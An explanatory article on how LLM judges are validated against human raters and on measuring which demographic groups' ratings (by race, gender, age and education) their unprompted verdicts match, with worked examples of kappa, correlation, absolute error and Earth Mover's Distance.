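# LLM judges and demographic groups: whose standards a single evaluator model applies

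## What an LLM judge does and whom it stands in for

An LLM judge is a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) that scores, labels or ranks text in place of a human rater. Researchers mostly use judges to grade the output of other language models. A few lines of code can mark a multiple-choice exam against an answer key, but there is no key for a letter of condolence, and hiring people to read thousands of such letters is slow and expensive. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests for language models) from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found that 17.1% used an LLM judge for at least part of the scoring and 3.1% used nothing else. The share has probably risen since then, given that *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) describes LLM judging as the dominant way to evaluate what language models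 write.

The people whom an LLM judge replaces do not all agree. Whether they find an email to a boss polite, or a joke offensive, depends partly on who they are. The judge still gives one rating, which may be closer to the ratings of some groups than of others, whether the groups differ by race, age, education, gender or country.

### From one item to a benchmark score

The procedure starts with an item, meaning the text to grade: a chatbot's reply to a question, say. The evaluator places the item inside a prompt with instructions, and sometimes adds a rubric (a list of criteria, with a description of what earns each score) or a correct answer for comparison. The judge then generates a verdict. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write this as

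E ← P(x ⊕ C)

where x is the item, C is the surrounding context, ⊕ stands for combining the two, P is the language model and E is the resulting evaluation. E can be a score on a scale such as 1 to 10, a yes or no, a choice between two answers, or a selection from a longer list.

A benchmark averages the judge's verdicts into a score. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, scored every answer out of 10, and the mean of the 160 scores was the tested model's result. GPT-3.5 got 7.94 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B got 2.61. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) listed these scores in a public ranking, next to ratings from 42,000 user votes and results on a multiple-choice exam. When the judge instead chooses between two answers,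 the usual summary is a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins.

### What the instructions leave open

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to tell her manager that she can't work on Saturday. Answer A is a polite two-sentence refusal, ready to send. Answer B is three paragraphs long. It apologizes, gives a reason, offers Monday evening instead, and adds some advice on tone. The judge is instructed to choose the more helpful answer.

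That instruction does not define "helpful". One reader wants something she can send at once, while another finds A useless because she thinks a refusal without an apology would harm her at work. The judge still has to output A or B, and whatever leads it to choose B (the length, the deference, the extra advice) becomes the meaning of "helpful" for that benchmark. A judge's implicit standard is the set of criteria it in effect applies when its instructions leave such a word undefined.

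Real prompts are longer than this one but leave much the same things unspecified. Zheng and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider factors such as "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail", but gave no weights and no rule for scoring an answer that is creative and slightly wrong. They acknowledge that their score combines all of these factors into one number. They also noticed that GPT-4's single scores and pairwise choices usually agreed, and inferred that the model had a "relatively stable internal rubric". A stable rubric is good for repeatability, but nobody wrote this one or can read it.

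*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that LLM judges often use their own reading of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt, and that they conflate criteria such as fluency and relevance. Researchers also sometimes omit or change the definitions. In SummEval, a collection of human-rated news summaries, the instructions to annotators defined fluency as well-written, grammatical individual sentences. Chehbouni and colleagues examined three later papers that tested LLM judges on the same data. One gave the judge no definition of fluency, another made up its own, and the third kept the original wording but labeled the bottom of the scale "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder.

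### How researchers check a judge against people

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to validate an LLM judge. Several people rate each item in a small validation set, and researchers merge the ratings into one aggregate label per item, by majority vote or by averaging. They then report how often the judge agrees with those labels. The people who supplied the ratings are the reference pool.

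Two raters will sometimes agree by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. Kappa can also measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how well the human raters agree with one another. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chatbots for undesirable behavior, is a typical recent example. Six annotators labeled 90 responses, with two annotators per response, and agreed with the judge 86.7% of the time. Kappa was only 0.71 because, by the formula, chance alone would produce about 54% agreement. The annotators agreed with each other about as well as they agreed with the judge.

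An LLM judge can agree with people on most responses and still be consistently stricter or more lenient than they are. In *The Culture Within* (2026), three human annotators and two LLM judges decided whether chatbot responses fitted a documented cultural norm. Of the 20 responses that all three people labeled, each judge matched the majority label on 18 (90%). Over the full set of annotations, though, the people accepted 59.0% of responses and the judges only about 49%. When a person and a judge disagreed, the judge was nearly always stricter.

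It also matters who the human raters are. Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judges with expert annotators, three per item. According to its ethics statement, the annotators' ratings may reflect the cultural and linguistic perspectives of a North American pool. An agreement rate from such a study describes a match with those people. Applying it to humans in general assumes that other people would give similar ratings, which is reasonable for arithmetic but doubtful for politeness.

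### From MT-Bench to JUDGE-BENCH

The 2023 MT-Bench study, which did much to popularize LLM judging, argued that GPT-4 can take the place of human raters if it agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. On the first question of each conversation, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, and two human raters agreed 81% of the time. Those figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its choice when the two answers swapped places, which together made up more than a third of the GPT-4–human comparisons. With them included, the rates were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random choice.

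Zheng and colleagues explain in an appendix that some of GPT-4's apparent lead over the humans comes from how agreement is calculated. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, so human agreement is 1/3. A judge that votes A, as two of the people did, agrees with two of the three and scores 2/3. The appendix therefore also compares GPT-4 and individual people with the majority vote. With ties included, GPT-4 matched the majority 67% of the time and individual people 81%. This comparison favors the people, because their own votes help form the majority, but it shows that whether GPT-4 is "as good as a human" depends a good deal on the measure.

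The larger problem was generalizing from one set of questions. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) introduced JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 human-rated datasets with more than 70,000 items, and tested 11 models on it. Agreement with the human ratings varied widely between datasets. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, reached a kappa of 0.84 on a dataset about which answer follows an instruction better. On three sets of safety ratings for chatbot conversations from the DICES project, its kappa was between −0.20 and −0.24. Its average over all the categorical datasets was 0.28.

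The safety result needs careful interpretation because models sometimes refused to rate sensitive material, and Bavaresco and colleagues filled those gaps with random ratings. Random ratings pull kappa toward zero, so they can't by themselves explain a negative value. The human raters also disagreed considerably, and individual crowd raters had a kappa of only about 0.3 with their own pool's aggregate label. On graded scales, the models agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts and models both rely on surface features, though differences between the datasets may account for part of that gap.

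These are models from 2024, but the unevenness shows up in later work too. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the average score of six judges (GPT-4o again and five others, most of them newer) with the average score of twelve graduate students, using an intraclass correlation (1 means identical scores). On a 0–5 scale, the correlation was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but 0.517 for MT-Bench answers. The students' averaged ratings on MT-Bench were reliable, at 0.899, so noise in the human ratings doesn't obviously explain the lower figure. Pooling all six benchmarks gave 0.853, which hides the weak agreement on MT-Bench.

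Even a high figure does not show that the score measures the quality it is supposed to measure, a property known as construct validity. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes such a failure. The study was meant to count false assertions by AI agents, but it asked the judge to flag any statement that conflicted with the facts, so the judge penalized agents that correctly reported a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges made the same error because the question itself was wrong. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges with small edits to a text and found them much better at staying consistent than at responding to relevant changes. They scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when an edit left the relevant content alone, and 0.319 for changing it when that content changed.

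### Two meanings of demographic bias

"Demographic bias in LLM judges" can refer to two different problems. One is unfair treatment of the people mentioned in a text, such as when a judge gives a cover letter a lower score because the applicant's name is Lakisha instead of Emily. Researchers can test for this by changing only the name. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) uses an LLM judge to look for unfair treatment by the models under test. The judge records whether a response favors a candidate from a privileged group, one from a marginalized group, or neither. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) also uses a judge to detect stereotypes in what models write.

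The other problem, and the subject here, is whose ratings the verdicts match. To study it, a researcher keeps the text fixed and compares the verdict with ratings from different groups of people. The text need not mention any group. A judge could treat the Irish and the Italians alike by giving a joke 2 out of 5 for offensiveness whichever of them it is about. If readers under 30 tend to give the joke a 2 and readers over 60 a 4, the verdict still matches the younger readers' ratings and not the older readers'.

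The usual validation can miss this second problem. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, the judge agreed with a single human annotator on 711 of 720 items (a kappa of 0.978). One annotator may be enough for a narrow question such as which candidate a response favors, but one person's ratings of offensiveness can't show how anyone else would have answered.

Judges also have faults that don't depend on who the raters are. They can favor an answer because of its position, length or formatting. Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's tests of five models.

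### Why disagreement can be information

Merging ratings into an aggregate label makes sense if each item has a correct answer and people sometimes miss it. Majority voting then cancels out the errors. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish such errors from two other reasons why ratings differ. Raters may reasonably interpret the item or the criterion differently: some people find longer answers more helpful and others find them less helpful, and whether a phrase is toxic can depend on the culture around it. A single rater may also find two options equally reasonable and pick one only because the form requires a choice.

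In the MT-Bench study, when a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's explanation and asked whether it was reasonable. Raters said yes in 75% of these cases but were willing to change their choice in only 34%. This suggests that many people kept their own choice while accepting that the opposite one was defensible.

Treating differences between reasonable ratings as noise can lead to choosing a worse judge. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate the toxicity of online comments. The judge that ranked best under the usual validation performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allows more than one reasonable rating.

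Averaging can also hide a difference between groups. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of a Reddit comment, with some swearing, that attacks male politicians over laws about women's bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive it was. With the scale numbered from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very), the men gave 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the women gave 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5. The most common rating among all eight is 3, so a judge that answers 3 matches the aggregate label, although five of the eight chose something else. Four raters per group are too few to draw conclusions about men and women in general, but the same arithmetic applies to larger groups. This is why Occhipinti and colleagues warn that a judge can match the aggregate and still diverge from every group behind it. They instead compare judges with each group's full distribution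 of ratings, which requires data on who each rater was and a way to measure the distance between two distributions.

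## How a judge's match with each group is measured

Few datasets contain several people's ratings of the same text together with each rater's demographics. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) cites a 2020 review in which only 12 of 63 offensive-language datasets came with detailed information about the annotators. As a result, studies of LLM judges and demographics tend to reuse the same few datasets.

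### Where the ratings come from

Pei and Jurgens built one of these sources, POPQUORN. They recruited 1,484 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and matched the sample to the US population by sex, age and race. Of these, 262 people rated how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were, and 506 rated how polite 3,718 workplace emails were, both on a scale from 1 to 5. The others answered reading questions or rewrote emails. Pei and Jurgens guessed that a rater's background would matter most in borderline cases, so they picked more borderline comments than is typical of Reddit. Group differences in POPQUORN may therefore be larger than they would be on ordinary comments.

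A sample that mirrors the population has few people from small groups. Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) report in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* that 13% of POPQUORN's raters are Black and 8% are Asian. Each Reddit comment in the dataset has 8.7 ratings on average, so a comment has, on average, about one Black rater and less than one Asian rater.

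In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the US for DICES-350, aiming for equal numbers of Asian, Black, Latine and White raters in each of three age groups. All of them rated the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias and similar problems with "yes", "no" or "unsure", and a rater who answered "yes" to any question was counted as judging the conversation unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 21 Asian, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 13 multiracial and 25 White raters.

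Every conversation in DICES-350 has more than 20 ratings from each of the four main racial groups. But each group's ratings come from the same 20 or so people, so if a few of them are unusually strict, the whole group looks strict on all 350 conversations. A larger companion set, DICES-990, has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from a pool of 173 people in the US and India.

*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) collected 16,299 ratings from 1,096 unpaid volunteers in 87 countries. The study put 600 short texts on LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments to learn something about themselves. Half of the texts described behavior to rate for social acceptability, and half were possible hate speech. Participants could see how their answers compared with those of an AI system and of people like them. Some groups gave far more ratings than others.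 On social acceptability, people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries gave 8,289 ratings, while people from the Baltic countries gave 140, or fewer than one for every two texts.

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) combined DICES-350 with POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness ratings and two sets of tweets, one rated for intimacy and the other for positive or negative sentiment. The resulting dataset, DEMO, has 147,297 ratings of 21,632 texts by 2,614 people, all in the US, and uses the same categories for gender, age, race and education throughout. Few of these people match on all four characteristics. The 261 people who rated tweets for intimacy included 16 White women aged 18–24 with a college degree, but only one Black man aged 35–39 with no education beyond high school.

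Occhipinti and colleagues used DEMO's intimacy, offensiveness and politeness ratings, and dropped any group with too few raters. This left 43,402 ratings by 971 people, about six per text. Their study therefore has no results for non-binary or Hispanic raters, or for anyone over 69.

### Exact and chance-corrected agreement

With such data, a researcher can compute a judge's match with each group separately. A judge's default alignment is its match when the prompt mentions no demographics, and its alignment gap is the difference between its matches with two groups. Both depend on how the researcher defines a match. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of LLM judges in medicine, lists agreement rate, Cohen's kappa and correlation as widely reported measures, but each can miss a real difference between groups.

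The agreement rate counts only identical answers. Four men rated the Reddit comment from the previous section 2, 2, 3 and 3 for offensiveness, and four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. When Occhipinti and colleagues gave the comment without mentioning demographics to Llama 3.1 70B, a downloadable model from Meta, its most likely rating was 4. None of the eight people chose 4, so the agreement rate is zero for both groups, although some people were one point away and others three. Alipour and colleagues used this measure for part of their analysis because about 60% of ratings matched exactly, but they acknowledge that it doesn't show how far apart the other ratings were or in which direction.

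The chance correction in Cohen's kappa can create a gap between groups that agree with the judge equally often. Suppose a judge flags 10 of 100 comments as offensive. Group A also flags 10, of which 5 are the same as the judge's. Group B flags 20, including all of the judge's 10. Each group disagrees with the judge on 10 comments, so the agreement rate is 90% for both. Chance agreement is 82% for group A and 74% for group B, because the groups flag different numbers of comments, and kappa is therefore 0.44 for A and 0.62 for B. This gap reflects a real difference, since the judge and group A often flag different comments, but the two kappas alone don't show that the judge missed half of what group B found offensive.

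Ordinary kappa also counts a miss by one point the same as a miss by four. Weighted kappa fixes this:

κ_w = 1 − Σ w_ij o_ij / Σ w_ij e_ij

Here o_ij is the share of items that the judge rated i and the person rated j, e_ij is the share expected by chance, and w_ij is the penalty for that combination. Researchers often use the squared distance, (i − j)², as the penalty. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge matched the experts' label on 66.7% of items on a five-level scale, but its weighted kappa was 0.84, which suggests that most of its misses were small. Squared penalties can be a drawback when comparing groups because they make small, consistent differences look minor, and the group differences that Pei and Jurgens estimated were all under half a point on the five-point scale.

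Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure for any number of raters, including cases where each person rates only some of the items:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Like weighted kappa, alpha can account for the size of each disagreement. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) gives the usual reading, in which an alpha below 0.67 is low. By that standard POPQUORN's raters agree poorly, with alphas of 0.29 for offensiveness and 0.43 for politeness. Low agreement doesn't make the ratings bad, since the offensiveness ratings, averaged per comment, correlated at 0.67 with scores other annotators produced by a different method.

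### Correlation with a group's average

Santy and colleagues averaged each group's ratings of each text and computed Pearson's correlation between those averages and the model's answers:

r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √[Σ(x_i − x̄)² · Σ(y_i − ȳ)²]

In this formula, x_i is the judge's rating of text i, y_i is the group's average rating of it, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all texts. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of ratings have a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

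Correlation subtracts the average from each set of scores, which removes any constant difference in strictness. *Judge's Verdict* describes a judge that scores everything 0.3 points too low and has a correlation of 0.95 with people, but a kappa of only 0.45. The problem is worse when comparing groups. If older readers rated every comment one point more offensive than younger readers did, any judge would have the same correlation with both groups. Correlation would show no alignment gap even though the groups disagreed about every comment.

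A single correlation also combines texts on which people agree with texts on which they don't. *Beyond correlation* (2024) argues that this can hide important errors in a judge's labels, so it analyzes texts separately according to how much their human ratings vary. Correlations with groups that gave few ratings can also be extreme. On hate speech, GPT-4's highest correlation with any group in *NLPositionality* was 0.85, with people in their seventies, who gave 24 ratings. Its correlation with people in their twenties, who gave 2,114 ratings, was 0.42.

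### Absolute error

Absolute error is the distance in scale points between the judge's rating and a person's, whichever is higher. Averaged over n ratings, it is

MAE = (1/n) Σ |x_i − y_i|

where y_i is now one person's rating and not a group average. Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, used this distance for GPT-4o and Claude on POPQUORN. They took three ratings per text and fitted a regression that predicts the distance from the rater's age, gender, race, occupation and education, while allowing for differences between individual raters and texts. A coefficient of 0.2 for a group means that the model was 0.2 points further from that group than from the reference group, with the other characteristics held constant. This is easy to interpret, and it separates race from education, say, which a simple comparison of two groups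 doesn't.

The distance has no direction, so a judge that is one point too strict for one group and one point too lenient for another has the same error with both. It also depends on how much a group's members disagree with each other. Llama's rating of 4 for the Reddit comment is on average 1.5 points from the men's ratings and 2 points from the women's. A rating of 2 would be only 0.5 points from the men's on average, but no single rating would average less than 1.5 points from the women's. Part of a judge's larger error with one group may therefore come from disagreement within that group.

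### Distance between whole distributions

An alternative is to keep all of a group's ratings for an item as a group label distribution, which is the share of the group that chose each point on the scale. For the Reddit comment, the distribution is (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) for the men and (0.5, 0, 0.25, 0, 0.25) for the women. These distributions differ even though both means are 0.375 on a scale from 0 to 1.

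Earth Mover's Distance (EMD), also known as the 1-Wasserstein distance, measures how far apart two distributions are. If each distribution is a row of piles of earth, EMD is the least work needed to turn one row into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it moves. On a scale with K points, this is

EMD(p, q) = Σ |P_k − Q_k|, summed over k = 1 to K − 1

where p is the judge's distribution, q is the group's, and P_k and Q_k are cumulative sums, meaning the share at point k or below. The difference |P_k − Q_k| is the amount of earth that has to cross from one side of the boundary between k and k + 1 to the other. EMD is largest when one distribution is entirely at the bottom of the scale and the other entirely at the top. All of the earth then moves K − 1 steps. Dividing by that maximum gives a similarity score between 0 and 1:

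s(p, q) = 1 − EMD(p, q) / (K − 1)

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used opinion polls to compare language models with 60 demographic groups in the US. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that their score was the average of s over the poll questions. Occhipinti and colleagues applied this score to judges' ratings of texts.

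Llama's distribution for the Reddit comment was (0.00, 0.07, 0.40, 0.52, 0.01). The cumulative sums are:

| | Up to 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Men | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Women | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Difference, Llama and men | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Difference, Llama and women | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

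For the men, EMD is 0.00 + 0.43 + 0.53 + 0.01 = 0.97, and s = 1 − 0.97/4, or about 0.76. For the women, EMD is 0.50 + 0.43 + 0.28 + 0.24 = 1.45, and s is about 0.64. Llama is therefore closer to the men by 0.12 on this comment, a difference that doesn't show up in exact agreement or the group means. This example is only an illustration, because with four raters per group, changing a single rating can move s by more than 0.1.

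On a five-point scale, a judge that is exactly one point off on every item still gets an s of 0.75, so a score of 0.76 does not mean 76% agreement. Seemingly small differences in s can therefore matter. Multiplying a difference by 4 converts it to scale points, so a gap of 0.05 is a fifth of a point. Like absolute error, s doesn't show whether the judge was too strict or too lenient.

Other distances ignore the order of the scale. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) adds up the absolute differences between the two distributions at each answer and halves the total:

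TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p_k − q_k|

If a whole group rates a comment 1, the halved sum is 1 whether the judge is certain of 2 or certain of 5. EMD is 1 in the first case and 4 in the second. The halved sum is a reasonable choice for answers with no natural order, but EMD is more informative for ratings of offensiveness.

### Reading a distribution from one judge

A group has a distribution because it has several members. A single judge has one because of how language models generate text. They produce it in tokens (words or parts of words), and at each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Occhipinti and colleagues listed the five ratings as options A to E and ended the prompt with the beginning of an answer, so that the next token would be a letter. They then read off the log-probability ℓ of each letter and rescaled the five probabilities to add up to 1:

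p_k = exp(ℓ_k) / Σ exp(ℓ_j), summed over the five letters j

If the five letters together had 98% of the probability and D had 51%, D's rescaled share would be 0.51/0.98, or 0.52. Rescaling would be misleading if the model would usually refuse or write something else, but the five letters had at least 96.7% of the probability in every model.

These probabilities may not match what a judge would write. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the first-token probabilities of instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow instructions, as most chatbots are) with their written answers to multiple-choice questions. The two often differed, and the study warns especially about sensitive topics, where models are more likely to refuse. Occhipinti and colleagues didn't compare their distributions with written answers. Schäfer and colleagues avoided the problem by using the label the model wrote,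 but this gives only one rating per prompt.

The two distributions also mean different things. Llama's 0.52 is the probability that the model itself answers 4, not a forecast that 52% of readers would choose 4, which nobody asked it to make. A judge that is certain of its rating can therefore never fully match a divided group. Its EMD equals the average absolute error, so, as in the previous example, its s can be at most 0.875 with the four men and 0.625 with the four women.

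### Why a vague judge can score well

The opposite problem arises with a judge that spreads its probability widely. Suppose a judge ignores the Reddit comment and gives each of the five ratings a probability of 0.2. Its cumulative sums are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. EMD is then 0.9 for the men and 0.6 for the women, which gives s = 0.775 and s = 0.85. This judge scores higher than Llama for both groups. It does well because some of its probability is always near the group's ratings, and especially well with the women because their ratings are spread out too.

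This matters because models differ greatly in how they spread their probability across ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues measured the spread on a scale from 0 (all probability on one rating) to 1 (all ratings equally likely). Base models, which haven't had instruction tuning, averaged 0.919, and instruction-tuned models averaged 0.274. A difference in s between the two types may therefore have little to do with whose judgments they match.

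To check for this, Occhipinti and colleagues also computed mode accuracy, which gives a judge credit only if its most likely rating is the group's most common one. A judge gains nothing from a flat distribution under this measure. But mode accuracy discards most of the information that makes distributions useful, and Llama gets no credit with either group on the Reddit comment. Mode accuracy therefore works better as a check on s than as a replacement for it.

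The human ratings also need a check, because a group with five raters on a text usually has a wider distribution of ratings than a group with one. Occhipinti and colleagues randomly chose one rating per group for each text, recomputed the gaps, and averaged the results over 20 such draws. They had to use a single rating because many texts had only one from a Black or Asian rater.

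## Which groups' judgments an unprompted judge matches best

Three studies have measured default alignment on ratings of English text by people in the US, all using POPQUORN. In all three, most judges matched White raters better than Black raters, though the gap was a fraction of a point on a five-point scale. Results for Asian raters, and for gender, age and education, are less consistent.

### Race

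Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments with LLMs*, tested nine models that are now old, including FLAN-T5 (2022), GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and small Llama, Mistral and Qwen models from 2024 that a later version of the paper added. The prompt asked how "a person" would rate a text's offensiveness or politeness from 1 to 5. For each text, Sun and colleagues averaged each group's ratings and took the absolute difference between that average and the model's answer. A regression then estimated how much larger this error was for one group than for another.

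On politeness, all nine models' errors were 0.07 to 0.27 points larger for Black and Asian raters than for White raters. The results for offensiveness were more mixed. GPT-4 was 0.22 points further from both Black and Asian raters than from White raters. For the Mistral and Qwen models, the difference between Black and White raters was not statistically significant, and Tulu2-7B, a small open model, was 0.07 points closer to Black raters than to White raters. Sun and colleagues conclude that all nine models are closer to White raters on both tasks, which slightly overstates what they found for offensiveness.

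Comparing a judge with group averages also tends to exaggerate these gaps. Suppose White and Black readers have the same mix of opinions about a comment, with a third of each group rating it 1, a third 2 and a third 3. The judge rates it 2. If three White raters give 1, 2 and 3, their average is 2 and the judge's error is zero. If there is only one Black rater, that person gives 1, 2 or 3, so the judge's error is 1, 0 or 1, which averages 0.67. The judge looks closer to White readers even though the two groups don't differ.

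POPQUORN has a similar imbalance, with six or seven White raters per Reddit comment and about one Black rater. Across comments, the White average has a standard deviation of 0.79, compared with 1.27 for the Black average and 1.15 for the Asian average. This would be expected if the Black and Asian averages often consist of a single rating.

Schäfer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, with individual ratings. They used 4,500 ratings of 1,500 comments and 11,151 ratings of 3,717 emails. One version of their prompt didn't mention demographics, and another told the model it was a person of any gender, race, age, occupation and education. Schäfer and colleagues reported the average because the two versions gave similar results.

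The table shows how much further each judge was from Black and Asian raters than from White raters, in scale points. "n.s." means the difference is not statistically significant.

| Judge | Task | Black raters | Asian raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Sun and colleagues) | Offensiveness | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o (Schäfer and colleagues) | Offensiveness | 0.22 | 0.09 (n.s.) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Schäfer and colleagues) | Offensiveness | 0.19 | 0.03 (n.s.) |
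| GPT-4 (Sun and colleagues) | Politeness | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o (Schäfer and colleagues) | Politeness | 0.14 | −0.08 (n.s.) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Schäfer and colleagues) | Politeness | 0.15 | 0.00 (n.s.) |

The gap for Black raters is about the same in both studies, so group averages can't fully explain it. The gap for Asian raters disappears. On offensiveness, this may only reflect a lack of data, because Asian raters gave just 336 of the 4,500 ratings and a gap of 0.2 points would be consistent with the GPT-4o result. The politeness estimates are precise enough to make a gap of 0.17 unlikely for either of the newer models.

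### Gender

On offensiveness, the two studies agree that gender makes little or no difference to how closely a model matches human ratings. Only one of Sun's nine models, FLAN-UL2, was significantly closer to women's ratings, by 0.05 points. Pei and Jurgens had found no significant difference between men's and women's offensiveness ratings, so there was little difference for a judge to reflect.

On politeness, both studies estimated that models were closer to women, but only Sun found significant differences. All nine of Sun's estimates were in that direction, five of them significantly, and the largest was 0.065 points for GPT-4. Schäfer and colleagues' estimate was nearly as large, at 0.05 points for both GPT-4o and Claude, but they report no significant gender effect because their estimates were less certain. The standard error, a measure of how uncertain an estimate is, was 0.03 in their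 regression and 0.012 for GPT-4 in Sun's. An estimate usually counts as significant if it is at least about twice its standard error, so Sun's 0.065 is significant and Schäfer's 0.05 is not.

The standard errors differ largely because the same people rated many emails. About 500 people supplied the politeness ratings, each rating roughly 50 emails. Some people's ratings are closer to a judge's than others' are, whatever the email. If several of these people happen to be women, women will look closer to the judge on hundreds of emails. Sun's regression allowed for differences between texts but not between raters, so it treated each of those emails as independent evidence about women in general.

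Schäfer's regression allowed for both. It estimated that raters' typical distances from GPT-4o vary with a standard deviation of 0.30 points. With about 250 men and 250 women, that variation alone gives the difference between the two groups a standard error of

0.30 × √(1/250 + 1/250) ≈ 0.027

which is most of the reported 0.03. Having the same people rate more emails would barely reduce it. Only recruiting more people would.

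The studies also tested different models and controlled for different characteristics, but their results are compatible. LLM judges may match women's politeness ratings more closely, but only by about 0.05 points, and POPQUORN has too few raters to confirm this.

### Age and education

Schäfer and colleagues found that both models' offensiveness ratings were further from those of older raters, by 0.01 points per year of age. That adds up to 0.4 points between a rater of 20 and one of 60, which would be larger than the difference between White and Black raters. But the published coefficient has only two decimal places, so the unrounded difference could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points. Age had no effect on how close the models were to raters on politeness.

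Education had the opposite pattern, with no effect on offensiveness but a large apparent effect on politeness. The models were 0.34 to 0.48 points further from people who hadn't finished high school than from people with a high school diploma or a degree. But people without a diploma gave only 76 of the 11,151 politeness ratings, so a few unusual raters could produce this result. The difference between people with a high school diploma and people with a college degree was only about 0.1 points.

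Even the significant effects are of little use for predicting any one rating. All the demographic characteristics together explained less than 2% of the variation in how far ratings were from the models' answers.

### Twenty-three open-weight judges

The study by Occhipinti and colleagues, from September 2026, is newer and much broader. They tested 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from five families (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3). The models had between 4 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Twelve were instruction-tuned and eleven were base versions of the same models, so they could compare each model before and after instruction tuning, except Qwen 3 32B, which has no public base version.

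Each model rated the intimacy of 1,992 tweets, the offensiveness of POPQUORN's Reddit comments and the politeness of its emails. The prompt included nothing about who was answering. Occhipinti and colleagues computed s against the 43,402 human ratings for each of 16 groups: two genders, eight age brackets, three races and three levels of education. They averaged s over the texts for each group and task, and gave the three tasks equal weight.

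All 11 base models and most of the instruction-tuned ones matched White raters best. On average, s was higher for White than for Black raters by 0.089 (0.36 rating steps) with base models and by 0.047 (0.19 steps) with instruction-tuned models. A gap of 0.19 steps would result if a judge did equally well with both groups on four texts out of five and was one point further from Black raters on the fifth. This gap is also close to the 0.14 to 0.22 points Schäfer and colleagues found for GPT-4o and Claude. The two measures are not identical, but they coincide for a judge that puts all its probability on one rating, and instruction-tuned models often come close to that.

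The results differed by task. All 12 instruction-tuned models were closer to White than to Black raters on politeness and intimacy, but only 9 were on offensiveness. The average gap on offensiveness was 0.023, or less than a tenth of a step, about half the gap Schäfer found with commercial models on the same Reddit comments. On politeness, half of the instruction-tuned models matched Asian raters best. Together with Schäfer's results, this makes a general gap between White and Asian raters doubtful.

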